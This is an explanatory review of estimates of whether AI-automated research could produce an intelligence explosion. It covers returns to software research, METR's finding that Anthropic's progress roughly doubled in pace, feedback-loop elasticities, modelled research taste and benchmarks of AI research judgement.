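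That is possible if the experiments that count are close to the size of the largest training runs. But under this assumption, Whitfill and Wu found that labour could not replace compute at all. Their data were poor, so their finding does not refute Forethought, but Forethought must assume both that large experiments are important enough to explain the small deduction and that extra researchers can easily do without them. The compute step is the weakest in Forethought's argument, and correcting it would more likely lower $r$ than raise it.

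### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

Chan and colleagues calculated how quickly progress would speed up if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates held. Averaged across the three fields, $\lambda$ is 1.40 and $\beta$ is 1.01, which gives returns of about 1.4. With compute bottlenecks left out, each doubling of software takes $2^{1.01 - 1.40}$, or 76%, as long as the one before. The pace has increased tenfold after 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, the recent pace for training efficiency:

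$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^{9}}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They present this as what would happen if $r$ stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared. The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from the present pace and leaves out the jump when AI takes over the research. But the value of $\lambda$ is hard to believe, because a $\lambda$ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio of $\lambda$ to $\beta$ is more reliable than either number.

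The speed of acceleration depends on the difference between the ratio's two terms, so the ratio alone doesn't determine it. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, as Forethought assumes, and the ratio stays the same, the pace takes about three years to increase tenfold. With Forethought's medians for all the parameters, it takes about ten years and 66 doublings, which is more doublings than Forethought thinks software has room for. The 17-month figure therefore depends heavily on an exponent that its own source doesn't trust.

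### A model far outside its range

Ho and Whitfill also object that the law of motion itself may be wrong for modelling takeoff, a problem that better data would not fix. Jones wrote it for whole economies, where the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but takeoff modellers apply it to a workforce that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years.

The law has no hard limit on how much research people can do in parallel. If a company's staff grows 2.3-fold a year, all the work it has ever done equals about 14 months of work by its present staff. A workforce 900 times as large would do that much work again in about half a day. Forethought's allowances for crowding and compute prevent software from doubling that quickly, but under the law enough researchers can still produce any amount of progress in any length of time. Ho and Whitfill object that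 even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. They would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an alternative equation in which research effort and the existing level of software are complements, so adding researchers helps only up to a limit set by how good the software already is. Ho and Whitfill like this feature but point out that the equation is harder to estimate.

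They would prefer researchers to spend less effort on analysing the existing data and more on running experiments. They suggest several:

- **Vary the compute.** Give different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each improves the software. This would test directly whether people can make progress without large experiments.
- **Vary the scale.** Take algorithms that work in small training runs and find out how many still help in large ones.
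- **Separate data from algorithms.** Train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. If most progress has come from better data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely, although AI could also help to filter data and create new problems to train on.

The first two would help most with the compute step in Forethought's chain, which now rests on judgement but could be measured. Ho and Whitfill don't expect them to settle the question. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading company's main training run, so very few organisations could do it.

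### Whether superhuman researchers would face better returns

Even a perfect estimate of the returns to research by humans might not apply to AI. In some ways AI would start at a disadvantage, because humans will have used up many of the best ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of gains that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

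AI systems weaker than ASARA will use up more of the remaining software improvements. Forethought says that if ASARA can speed up software progress 30-fold, its predecessors may already have sped it up tenfold. Yet the last step of Forethought's chain assumes that progress continues at its historical pace until 2030. If software improved by six orders of magnitude before ASARA instead of three, that step would subtract 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the chain would end at about 0.7.

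Training runs can take three months or more, which could also slow AI researchers down. Forethought tested a version of its model in which a company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. In a typical explosion, the pace of progress then doubles after six doublings of software instead of five. This barely changed the chance of three years of progress in one year. Long training runs may therefore matter less than they first appear to, provided companies can keep shortening them.

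The main reason to expect better returns is that AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous. Chan and colleagues point out that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, Forethought's factor of 2 for capability would be too low. Ho and Whitfill agree that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high, but note that intelligence may also be the output that matters. In that case, output has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, which would make $r$ lower.

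Less crowding among AI copies would also raise $r$. If $\lambda$ rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and nothing else changed, Forethought's median $r$ would rise from 1.2 to 1.8, although the copies' shared blind spots could cancel some of that gain.

*Efficiency vs Capability* starts from the same doubt about replacing a genius with a crowd, but derives a stricter condition for an explosion. In its model, software progress helps AI research by making AI more efficient, which lets a company run more AI researchers, and more capable, which lets them do more of the tasks that otherwise need humans. Neither can make up for a lack of the other, because the remaining human tasks limit progress if capability stops improving, and a fixed supply of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks if efficiency does. Each has its own returns, and progress accelerates indefinitely only if both are above 1.

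The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of its simulations. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of them, so on this account greater AI capability would not justify Forethought in doubling $r$. The 1.07 estimate does not account for scarce experiment compute, and a 7% deduction for it would bring the estimate below 1.

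The model may underestimate the returns to research because it measures efficiency by the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks, which leaves out any gain from AI doing those tasks better than any human could. If superhuman researchers get much more out of each experiment, the returns could be well above 1.07. But the simulated outcomes also depend heavily on the speed of efficiency progress, which researchers can already measure, at least in part. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

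## What today's feedback strength says about later feedback

AI systems now do part of the research at the companies that build them, so researchers can try to measure the feedback loop directly instead of inferring it from years when people did all the work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But takeoff models require an estimate of the loop's strength after AI has replaced the remaining people, and that strength could change a good deal before then.

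### The price of one more point

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the feedback loop's present strength by multiplying three elasticities. Progress accelerates by itself only if the product is above 1. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

- **Capability from better algorithms.** In Epoch AI's data, ten times the training compute goes with a score about 15 points higher. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency does the same, so one extra point takes about 15% more efficiency.
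- **Returns to research.** They estimate that efficiency, research staff and compute have each roughly tripled every year. This gives returns of about 1, so 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort.
- **Research effort from capability.** There is almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. Each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% to pay for the next one.

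Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold uplift, and spreading this evenly over the 16 points gives

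$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% per point. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken an uplift of nearly 12x. Chan and colleagues rely on this calculation when they write that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. People tend to exaggerate in self-reports, and the survey covered their own work, which is only one input to research. If labour has a weight of 0.5, four times the labour gives twice the research effort, which lowers the figure to about 4% per point. In addition, the engineers were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

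But the threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues collected published estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The threshold falls to 7% at the highest rate, which would make the loop already strong enough, and rises to about 42% at the lowest. They call the calibration very rough, and its result depends on which growth rate one picks.

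### Why the strength will change

An average over 16 points is also weak evidence about the latest one. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped AI research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain had risen steadily from zero and averaged 9%, the gain from the sixteenth point would have been about 17%, which is above the threshold.

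Their other way of estimating this link shows why it should strengthen. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the gain from a more capable AI equals the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a number that compares better AI with more copies of it. They put that number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. At 0.3, the loop reaches the threshold when running AI takes half the research budget, but at 0.15 even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

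The share of the research budget spent on running AI is probably still small, which would make the feedback loop weak today, and it will grow as AI takes over more of the work. Its final size depends on how much of the budget still has to go to experiments. If running AI and running experiments each ended up with half, the strength of the loop would be between about 0.5 and 1. Today's share is not enough to determine the final one, because companies still pay people to do much of the research.

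The feedback loop could also weaken again. Suppose half of the compute for training goes to a process AI can improve and half to one it can't. Making the first process 100 times as efficient would almost double overall efficiency, and improving it further would add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making models cheaper to run, and to help less with designing new architectures.

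### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured how fast the company's AI was improving, which is the output of the feedback loop. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated a speedup of about 2x for well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but did not otherwise pay it.

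The estimate fell to 1.4x once it included other companies' models. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. As Lorica notes, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

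A doubled pace sounds like the start of an explosion, but a loop that is too weak to sustain itself can produce one too. Growth in staff and compute would cause some progress even without a loop. If the loop has a strength of $f$, each unit of that progress leads to $f$ more units, which lead to $f^2$ more, and so on. When $f$ is below 1, the pace eventually settles at

$$1 + f + f^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

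times what it would have been. A strength of 0.5 is enough to double it. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% per point, or 0.56, would multiply it by about 2.3, which is close to what METR found. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times corresponds to strengths of 0.23 to 0.67.

These figures assume that the pace has already settled. If it is still rising, the feedback is stronger than these figures imply, and its strength could be above 1, in which case the pace would never settle. A single measurement of the pace is consistent with both possibilities, but a series of measurements, together with records of staff and compute, could begin to tell them apart.

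In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) finds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also estimates how much AI must be helping researchers. Software is only one source of AI progress, so software progress must have sped up by more than the total, perhaps 2 to 3 times. Labour is in turn only one input to software progress. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift to labour must be the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because faster progress has used up easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

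The squaring depends on how labour and compute combine, which is disputed. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, the same speed-up takes 8 to 27 times as much labour. If the weights are equal but $\rho$ is −0.4, the value borrowed from manufacturing, it takes about 5 to 22 times as much. One therefore can't infer the uplift from the pace without knowing how the two combine.

If the self-reports are right, the loop may have passed the threshold recently. At 15% per point, raising the uplift from 4x to 12x would take about seven points. If the newer models were less than seven points better, the gain per point was above the threshold. If labour has a weight of 0.5, they would have to be less than about three and a half points better. Anyone with the scores of Anthropic's internal models could check this, but the check would still depend on the self-reports, which are the weakest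 evidence here.

Few people had expected so much acceleration by now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave 8%.

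Outsiders also have less information than METR did. According to Mowshowitz, including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7x to 1.9x. METR also saw training compute for each domain, measurements from several stages of training, and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop the pace from rising over the next year. This redaction matters most because that finding bears more directly on later feedback than anything else in the assessment.

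Anthropic's public account was more cautious than its private one. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic privately put the speed-up just below 2 and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

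### Fast progress on some tasks only

METR's "well-specified tasks" also make extrapolation difficult for another reason. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which produce economic value in general. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so the feedback could be strong enough to speed up algorithmic progress while AI's ability to do most other work improved at the same pace as before.

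Broad capabilities can accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving them. Those improvements might stop if, for example, ordinary scaling is enough to surpass people at optimising code, but work in messier fields needs data that nobody has. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, alongside slow progress wherever success is hard to check. Narrow and broad acceleration are not sharply distinct, since a system that optimises for benchmarks might discover a much better way to learn from little data, which would help with everything.

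Takeoff models usually put all of AI progress on one scale of effective compute, so they can't represent some capabilities improving faster than others. A benchmark index may overstate how much better AI has become at research, because choosing a promising direction is much harder to check than making code run faster. If only narrow capabilities accelerate, the resulting AI will be extraordinarily good at some things but may not be superintelligent.

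### Cheaper AI labour and fewer human tasks

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* divides progress differently, into cheaper AI labour (efficiency) and a smaller share of tasks that only humans can do (capability). Its estimate of efficiency returns compares two growth rates. AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient a year, while staff at leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. As continuous rates these are 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing one by the other gives 1.07. *Efficiency vs Capability* estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons:

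$$\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{0.39 \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

Here $g_h$ is the growth rate of the time horizon, $s$ is the fraction of that growth due to software, and $g_R$ is the growth rate of staff. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, $\sigma$, is 0.61. The parameter $k$ describes how research work is spread over tasks of different lengths. Its value of 1.31 means that every doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

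The lower of the two returns determines the feedback only in the long run. Before then, the feedback also depends on how much AI labour a company has. The table below applies the paper's equations and central estimates to two companies with fixed human staff and fixed compute. Both start when AI can do half of all research tasks. Progress accelerates wherever the figure in the table is above 1.

| AI labour at the start | Feedback when AI can do 50% of tasks | 80% of tasks | 99% of tasks |
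|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times the human labour | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Equal to the human labour | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The first company has plenty of AI labour, so the human-only tasks hold it back and automating more of them helps a lot. The second has little, so automating more tasks mostly spreads the same AI labour more thinly. The two companies have identical returns, and the feedback at both ends up at 1.07, but someone measuring it halfway through automation would expect a rapid explosion at the first company and none at the second.

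A single measurement of the whole loop can therefore mislead in either direction. Measuring efficiency and capability separately is better, but it still requires assuming that both returns stay constant. The figure of 60% per doubling comes from 96 tasks in METR's suite, and the model extends it to research projects much longer than any of them. Some tasks always remain human-only in the model, and according to the paper, analysing full automation would require a different model.

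### What companies could release

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and publish to estimate the feedback loop. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on similar indicators, including how much slow processes, such as long training runs, hold back progress. They also propose measures that would help outsiders notice an intelligence explosion as it begins, such as the fraction of research contributions that AI produces. The table combines these requests with those in *Efficiency vs Capability*.

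| Data | What they would inform | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, and the cost of running models at a fixed level of performance | Growth of software efficiency, and so the returns to research | Returns once AI does the research |
| Research spending on people, experiments and running AI, year by year | Growth of research effort, and the weight of each input | The weights once people are no longer needed |
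| Randomised trials comparing a newer AI with an older one | Research effort gained per index point | The gain from AI better than any that exists |
| Trials that vary labour and compute separately | Elasticity of substitution | Ratios of labour to compute beyond those tried |
| Efficiency of algorithms at several scales | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does | Which algorithms AI would find if compute stopped growing |
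| How far AI has automated each kind of research task | How quickly the human-only share shrinks | How hard the last tasks are to automate |

Some of these data already exist. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it has published only the totals. Randomised trials would cost more. As a cheap substitute for trials that vary labour and compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Managers at least have experience with changes of that size.

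Efficiency data look like the best data to start with. In the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability*, learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. These percentages cover only uncertainty within the model, so they leave out the chance that the returns change as AI takes over, which no measurement of past efficiency can rule out.

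Before full automation, companies with good data could find out whether the gain from each extra point is above or below the threshold, and whether it is rising. They could also learn whether efficiency has kept up with research effort so far. This would be enough to detect a self-sustaining acceleration that began while people were still doing some of the research, and to rule out models that fail to reproduce the present pace.

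Cunningham and colleagues' measurement of the returns to research will become less reliable as the feedback loop gets stronger, because they can calculate returns from growth rates only while efficiency grows at a roughly steady pace. They don't expect the calculation to hold if AI pushes progress off that steady path, and they list measuring returns under those conditions as future work.

AI labour is much easier to multiply than human labour, so companies can already imitate one feature of full automation, a very high ratio of labour to compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI in place of people in trials that vary labour and compute. A company could give one team a hundred times as many AI researchers as another, with the same compute for experiments, to test a ratio that no human workforce has reached. Cunningham and colleagues also report that AI working alone on an algorithm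 often seems to run into diminishing returns quickly, and such a trial could measure how quickly. But the trial would measure this for many of today's AI researchers, and a smaller number of much better ones might not reach diminishing returns at the same point.

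## Research taste beyond the human range

In the AI Futures Model, compute limits how many experiments a company can run, but better research taste makes each one worth more. The fastest takeoffs in the model usually come from improving taste.

The speed of a modelled takeoff depends mainly on how much better the best human researchers are than ordinary ones, and on how quickly AI taste improves. The forecasters estimate both from the human range, then assume that roughly the same pattern continues above it.

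Kwa's simpler model for METR leaves out research taste, partly because the AI Futures Model needs about six extra parameters to represent it. Kwa treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding requires. Most of the model's simulations still reach 300 to 3,000 times present research output by 2035, with compute growing throughout. But Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

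### What the best researcher is worth

The AI Futures Model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1. Other researchers follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. Each standard deviation (SD) above the median therefore multiplies taste by the same factor. In December 2025, Lifland's median estimate was that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. That percentile is 3.1 SDs above the median, so each SD multiplies taste by

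$$3.7^{1/3.1} \approx 1.53$$

In August 2026, Lifland raised the 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo's figure was already about 4, and Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, chose 4.35.

The evidence for the human spread includes a survey with 12 respondents, which the forecasters say to take with "a huge grain of salt". They used it to check whether the gain per standard deviation (SD) is the same near the top as lower down, as the lognormal shape requires. They compared the gain per SD from the 90th percentile to the top with the gain per SD from the median to the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and 0.95 if the best of 100. The lognormal shape fits the respondents' beliefs about human researchers, but nobody has checked those beliefs against what researchers get out of their experiments.

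AI researchers' pay varies far more than their taste does in the model. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives rough figures of $50,000 a year for postdoctoral researchers and more than $30 million for a few stars at AI companies. If pay reflected taste, 3.7 would be much too low, but Epoch AI says the naive explanation is that the stars are simply vastly better. A small difference in taste could justify an enormous salary, because someone who directs $1 billion worth of experiments and chooses them 5% better than the next candidate adds about $50 million in value.

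The model also calculates a company's taste as the average over all its researchers, with AI replacing any human whose taste is worse than its own. The company's taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces the weakest researchers, then quickly once everyone relies on the AI's judgement.

Kwa objected that this averaging undervalues the best researchers. In the model, the top 0.3% supply only about 1% of a company's taste, although in practice they may set the direction for everyone else. The forecasters had meant to change the averaging but ran out of time, and a more accurate version would have to account for how much compute each researcher controls. If the best researchers already steer the company, replacing everyone with AI at their level would yield less than the 3.4-fold improvement the average implies.

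### How fast AI taste improves

The other main input is the slope, the number of human SDs of taste that AI gains from a year of progress at the recent pace. Lifland's median is 2.3, up from 2.1 before August 2026. Halstead's is 2.69 and Kokotajlo's is 3. At 2.3, AI would need about 16 months of such progress to go from the level of a median researcher to that of the best in a thousand, and at 3 it would need about a year. Kwa lists the slope first among the inputs that determine how long takeoff lasts.

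A "year" here is an amount of effective compute, which a company could gain in much less than a calendar year during takeoff. In the model's December medians, taste doubles 0.248 times for each doubling of effective compute. One SD equals 0.61 doublings of taste, so AI gains about 0.41 SDs per doubling of effective compute, or 1.35 SDs per OOM. At a slope of 2.1 SDs per "year", a "year" is therefore about 1.55 OOMs. That is close to the recent pace of about 1.7 OOMs per calendar year, based on the model's estimate of four OOMs of improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which were released 29 months apart.

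The forecasters had no history of AI research taste to extrapolate from, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. This is better than a bare guess because it uses AI's actual progress, expressed in units that apply to any skill. It also makes sense to expect research taste to improve along with other skills, since the same training improves many of them at once.

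Research taste is harder to measure than most skills on which AI has been scored. Success at playing a game or writing code can be checked within minutes, and training can reward it. Testing a research direction may take months and a lot of compute, and people may still disagree about whether it was worth pursuing. The historical record of how quickly AI crosses the human range is also likely to favour skills that AI learned quickly. Nobody knows how long the crossing will take for skills AI still lacks, so they are easy to leave out.

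The analogy is even weaker above the human range. AI can learn from examples of human work until it matches the best humans, but then it has nobody left to imitate. In games, AI kept improving by playing against itself, because the rules determine who won. In research, only experiments can show whether a judgment was right, and during takeoff they are scarce relative to the number of AI researchers.

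*You can't skip exploration* describes taste as a learned feel for the value of information. A commenter on the AI Futures Model applied a similar idea to takeoff, arguing that researchers learn taste by seeing how experiments turn out. Taste therefore builds up with the number of experiments and how much researchers learn from each, and it goes out of date as research moves on to new methods and larger scales. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would give an AI only a one-time boost.

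In the AI Futures Model, by contrast, AI taste depends only on effective compute. If the commenter is right, a company that can't run more experiments will also find it harder to improve its AI's taste, and the slope should fall just when the model's results depend on it most. An AI could still learn from every experiment at the company, while each human researcher follows only a few. That large advantage could make it better than any human without extra experiments, but it wouldn't keep its taste improving at the same rate.

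The analogy is therefore a reasonable way to estimate roughly how fast AI might cross the human range in research with clear results, but it gives little reason to expect the same slope above that range.

### When taste alone sustains acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research, and neither better coding nor more compute adds anything. The number of experiments stays constant, so research effort grows only as taste improves. Let $m$ be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With training compute fixed, effective compute grows only through software, and taste is proportional to $S^m$. The law of motion then becomes

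$$\frac{\dot{S}}{S} = k\,S^{\,m-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ again measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Progress accelerates if $m$ is greater than $\beta$, which the forecasters call a taste-only singularity. This is the same condition as in Forethought's model, with better taste in place of extra AI labour, so $m/\beta$ corresponds to $r$.

In December 2025, Lifland's medians were 0.248 for $m$ and 0.315 for $\beta$, which makes $m/\beta$ about 0.79. Each doubling of software therefore takes about 5% longer than the last. The forecasters instead count doublings of research speed, which in this case is proportional to taste. Software has to double about four times for taste to double once, so the 5% delays build up:

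$$2^{\frac{\beta}{m}-1} = 2^{\frac{0.315}{0.248}-1} \approx 1.2$$

Each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. In Forethought's median case, counted the same way, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before.

Successive doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's parameters. In 17%, they sped up at least as sharply as in AI 2027, where each took about 70% as long as the last. The forecasters attribute most of the change since AI 2027 to the slope. AI 2027 did not estimate it separately, and worked backwards from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher.

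Takeoff can still be fast when the condition fails, because compute grows and coding improves further in the full model. Kwa reports that many simulations without a taste-only singularity reach superintelligence quickly, though the median simulation takes five years from the Automated Coder. In August 2026, the forecasters began accounting for the time needed to train a new AI before a software improvement takes effect, which lowered the estimated chance of a very fast takeoff.

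The revised estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. The table below shows what each forecaster's figures imply if everything else stays at Lifland's December medians.

| Forecaster | Slope | Worth of the best in a thousand | $m$ | Each doubling of research speed takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
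| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

If the best researcher in a thousand is worth 4 median ones, the threshold is a slope of about 2.5. The forecasters' other parameters differ too, so the table doesn't reproduce their forecasts. But it shows how precisely the slope must be known. Data on how fast AI learned other skills can't establish whether the slope is 2.3 or 2.7, which are on opposite sides of the threshold.

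### Nine standard deviations above the median

A superhuman researcher's taste comes from continuing the human curve. Kwa asked what this would mean for a researcher 9 SDs above the human median. Rounding the 3.1 SDs between the median and the best in a thousand down to 3, the answer is

$$3.7^{9/3} = 3.7^3 \approx 50$$

so each of this researcher's experiments would be worth about 50 of a median researcher's. Kwa had "no idea" whether that was right. With 4 in place of 3.7 the answer is 64, and with Halstead's 4.35 it is 82, so small disagreements about human researchers become large ones about superhuman researchers.

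No human has ever had research taste 9 standard deviations (SDs) above the median. On a bell curve, about one person in $10^{19}$ would be more than 9 SDs above it, and only about $10^{11}$ people have ever lived. At Lifland's slope of 2.3 SDs per year's worth of progress, AI would go from the median to that level after about four such years.

The forecasters replied that their model also has a limit on taste, so growth is somewhat slower than the simple formula implies. They consider the formula a good approximation around the human range, where the survey gives it a little support. The survey can't show where the formula stops being a good approximation.

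The SD is also only one possible scale for skill beyond the human range. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* compares it with rank order, in which an AI one OOM above the best human is as rare as the best person in a group ten times as large. In its example, six OOMs of progress raise AI six OOMs in rank order in most research fields. An AI that started level with the best human in a field of a thousand would then be as rare as the best in a billion.

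The two scales give very different values for taste. An AI that reaches best in a billion by rank order is 6 SDs above the median on a bell curve, and its taste is about 13 with Lifland's December figures. If AI instead gains 1.35 SDs per OOM, as those figures imply, the same six OOMs take it from 3.1 to 11.2 SDs and its taste to about 110. Each further step in rank order adds fewer SDs because the tail of the bell curve thins out quickly. Redwood Research prefers SDs because rank order seems too cautious at the top of the human range and beyond, but describes this as a current guess.

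Whether a taste of 50 is possible depends on the available experiments as well as the researcher. Suppose a median researcher's experiments pay off one time in five and every payoff is worth the same. The highest possible taste would then be 5, and a researcher with a taste of 3.7 would already succeed 74% of the time. A taste of 50 would require median researchers to succeed at most one time in 50, or some experiments to be worth far more than the ones people choose now.

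The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about much the same thing. One thought that a few experiments account for most of the value, in which case much better taste could be worth a great deal. Taste also includes learning more from each result, so a failed experiment might be worth more to a better researcher. But the information in a set of experiments limits what even an AI 9 SDs above the median can learn from them.

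### Tests of AI research judgement

Researchers have started to test whether AI can tell good research ideas from bad ones. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write AI safety research proposals, partly from the questions behind 93 human proposals in a programme run by Anthropic. AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs in which one proposal scored at least two points higher than the other and the researchers were strongly confident.

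In the benchmark, an AI has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, while other researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on other benchmarks.

With so few pairs, each AI's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Narrowing that to 3 points would take about 1,000 pairs. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real, but the test can't reliably rank the AIs. Fable 5 also scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. They think future models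 could close the gap.

The human figure also depends on how Baig and colleagues built the benchmark. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion for judgements the researchers felt strongly about, and to 77% when the benchmark included only large differences in score. The 77% therefore describes the clearest cases, and a researcher choosing between two good proposals may do much worse.

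A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor Fable 5 a fair chance. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and said that Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More effort could raise both scores, and it isn't clear which would rise more.

*TASTE* is most useful for estimating how good AI's taste will be when takeoff begins, which is another input to the AI Futures Model. Repeating it with newer models could also provide evidence about the slope. But it can't measure superhuman taste, because it treats whatever the researchers preferred as the correct answer. If they were right about 85% of the pairs, an AI that was right about all of them would score 85%, losing points on the pairs they got wrong. The score also doesn't show how much more a company would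 learn by following the AI's choices.

A 2026 study had leading models sort research pitches into four tiers of quality. The models were right 31.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Human evaluators did somewhat better, but agreement between them was close to zero. The researchers argue that institutions nevertheless sort research reliably, because many people judge it repeatedly. They trained four models on that institutional record.

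The lack of agreement is relevant to estimates of the human spread, but it doesn't show whether to revise them up or down. It could arise because nobody judges research proposals well, in which case the best researchers may be hardly better at it than ordinary ones, or because a few people judge very well and most judge badly, in which case the spread may be wide. To tell these apart, someone would have to follow the same people's choices and see how the research turned out.

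Using outcomes instead of opinions would also remove the ceiling on scores. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* introduces TastyBench, which uses how quickly papers gather citations as a proxy for the quality of their ideas. An AI could in principle predict citations better than any human. But citations also depend on how well known the researchers are and which topics are popular, so an AI could score well by learning what other researchers like to cite.

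One reader of the TastyBench post suggested first finding out whether human researchers can score well on such a test. The reader also proposed asking an AI how to defeat DiffPure, a defence against attacks on AI systems. The AI's training data would end just after DiffPure was published, and an evaluator would judge how close its plan came to DiffAttack, an attack that later worked. Humans who don't know the answer could take the same test, which would place AI on the human scale that the slope uses.

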